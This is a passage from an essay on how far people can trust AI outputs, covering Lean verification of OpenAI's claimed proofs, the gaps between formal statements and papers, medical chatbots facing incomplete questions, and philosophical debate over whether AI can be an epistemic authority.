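The check does not show that the formal statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to show that a customer's deposits minus her withdrawals can never fall below zero. If he enters both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a proof of this for every customer, because it defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0. The proof is valid, but customers can still go overdrawn. Somebody who understands the problem has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. This can be much easier than reading the proof, since even a theorem whose proof runs to hundreds of pages may be stated in a few lines. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements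 matched the original problems.

The check also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof, which wrongly factorizes the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and relies on both factors being non-negative, although *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot found the correct factorization, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

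Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in a more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code reach different estimates by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. They also prove that no computer program could translate every possible mathematical text faithfully, but this result concerns the hardest cases, and people can still compare one paper with its code.

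The mismatch is probably not fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. A mathematician who wants to use the theorem can rely on the Lean proof if experts have confirmed the formal statement, but she should check the paper's argument herself before borrowing, say, an intermediate estimate from page 95.

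Outsiders can't apply any of these checks to OpenAI's next large claim. On 26 October, the company said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day has a sound mathematical basis. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The members say they want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. Until then, outsiders can judge the claim only by OpenAI's record, which includes both the Navier–Stokes result and the three withdrawn manuscripts.

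### Advice that no program can check

A patient who asks a chatbot whether his headache is serious is in a worse position than the mathematician, who can check an answer with a program like Lean. The patient can look up the maximum dose of a painkiller or ask a pharmacist whether it is safe with his other pills, but he can't check the judgement that his headache is harmless. The headache may go away whatever he does, and if he has something dangerous, he may find out too late.

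He therefore has to rely on the system's record, and the record may come from a different task. An exam question usually contains everything a good doctor would need for the answer. The patient writes his own question, and he may not think to mention that he takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more likely after a fall. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time when it has all the relevant facts, but only 60 per cent of the time when one is missing, and that four patients in ten leave one out. It will then be right for

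(0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.81,

or 81 per cent of patients. Its medical knowledge is the same in both situations, but the exam result overstates how far these patients can rely on it.

A defender of the chatbot could say that it is competent only with complete descriptions, so its other errors lie outside its field. The makers could fairly have stated this limit beforehand, but it is little help to a patient who doesn't know which facts are relevant. A better chatbot would ask about other medicines and recent falls before it answered, as a good doctor would. Testing a system on real patients' incomplete questions would show whether it asks for the missing facts.

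### Can a machine be an authority?

Zagzebski would let an authority's belief replace a person's own reasons if he conscientiously judges that this will bring him closer to the truth. An AI system accurate enough to be right more often than its user seems to meet this condition, but philosophers disagree about whether such a system can be an authority at all.

One reason for doubt is that Zagzebski's condition refers to what the authority *believes*, and it is controversial whether language models believe anything. A defender can restate the condition in terms of the system's answers. The patient wants to know whether his headache is dangerous, and his reason for deferring is that the answers tend to be right, whatever goes on inside the system.

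If accuracy is enough to make something an authority, it is hard to say why a thermometer isn't one. A nurse rightly believes the thermometer when its reading conflicts with how a child's forehead feels, yet nobody calls it an authority on fever. Someone who thinks authority requires more than accuracy may say that an authority understands the subject and can be held responsible for what she says. A cardiologist can explain why she thinks a valve is sound, reconsider when a colleague objects, and lose her licence if she is careless. Unlike a thermometer, a language model can also produce explanations and revise them, but it is disputed whether this amounts to understanding, and the model can't lose a licence.

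The dispute is partly about the word "authority", but part of it has practical consequences. A person can replace his own reasons with an authority's verdict only if there is a single verdict to adopt. Suppose the patient asks the chatbot whether his headache is dangerous and it answers no, but when he asks again in slightly different words it answers yes. He can't follow the rule "believe what it tells you", because it has told him both. Human experts also change their minds and contradict themselves, but a doctor who did so within a minute, with no new information, would lose her patient's confidence. As long as rewording a question can change a model's answer, the patient has better reason to treat each answer as evidence and weigh it with what he already knows, as Lackey recommends for human experts.

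This argument applies to current systems, and it would be much weaker if they became consistent. If a system gave the same answer every time and was right in 99 out of 100 cases like his, he would have as good a reason to defer to it as Zagzebski's argument requires, at least on questions where he knew his description left out nothing relevant.

A mathematician can trust a Lean proof without deferring to the model that wrote it, since she would accept the same proof from anyone. If a manuscript hasn't been checked, she may want to know whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and OpenAI has given different answers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated proofs that the company had helped to formalize, and said that the company took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI described the manuscripts it released in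 October as raw research data, and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.
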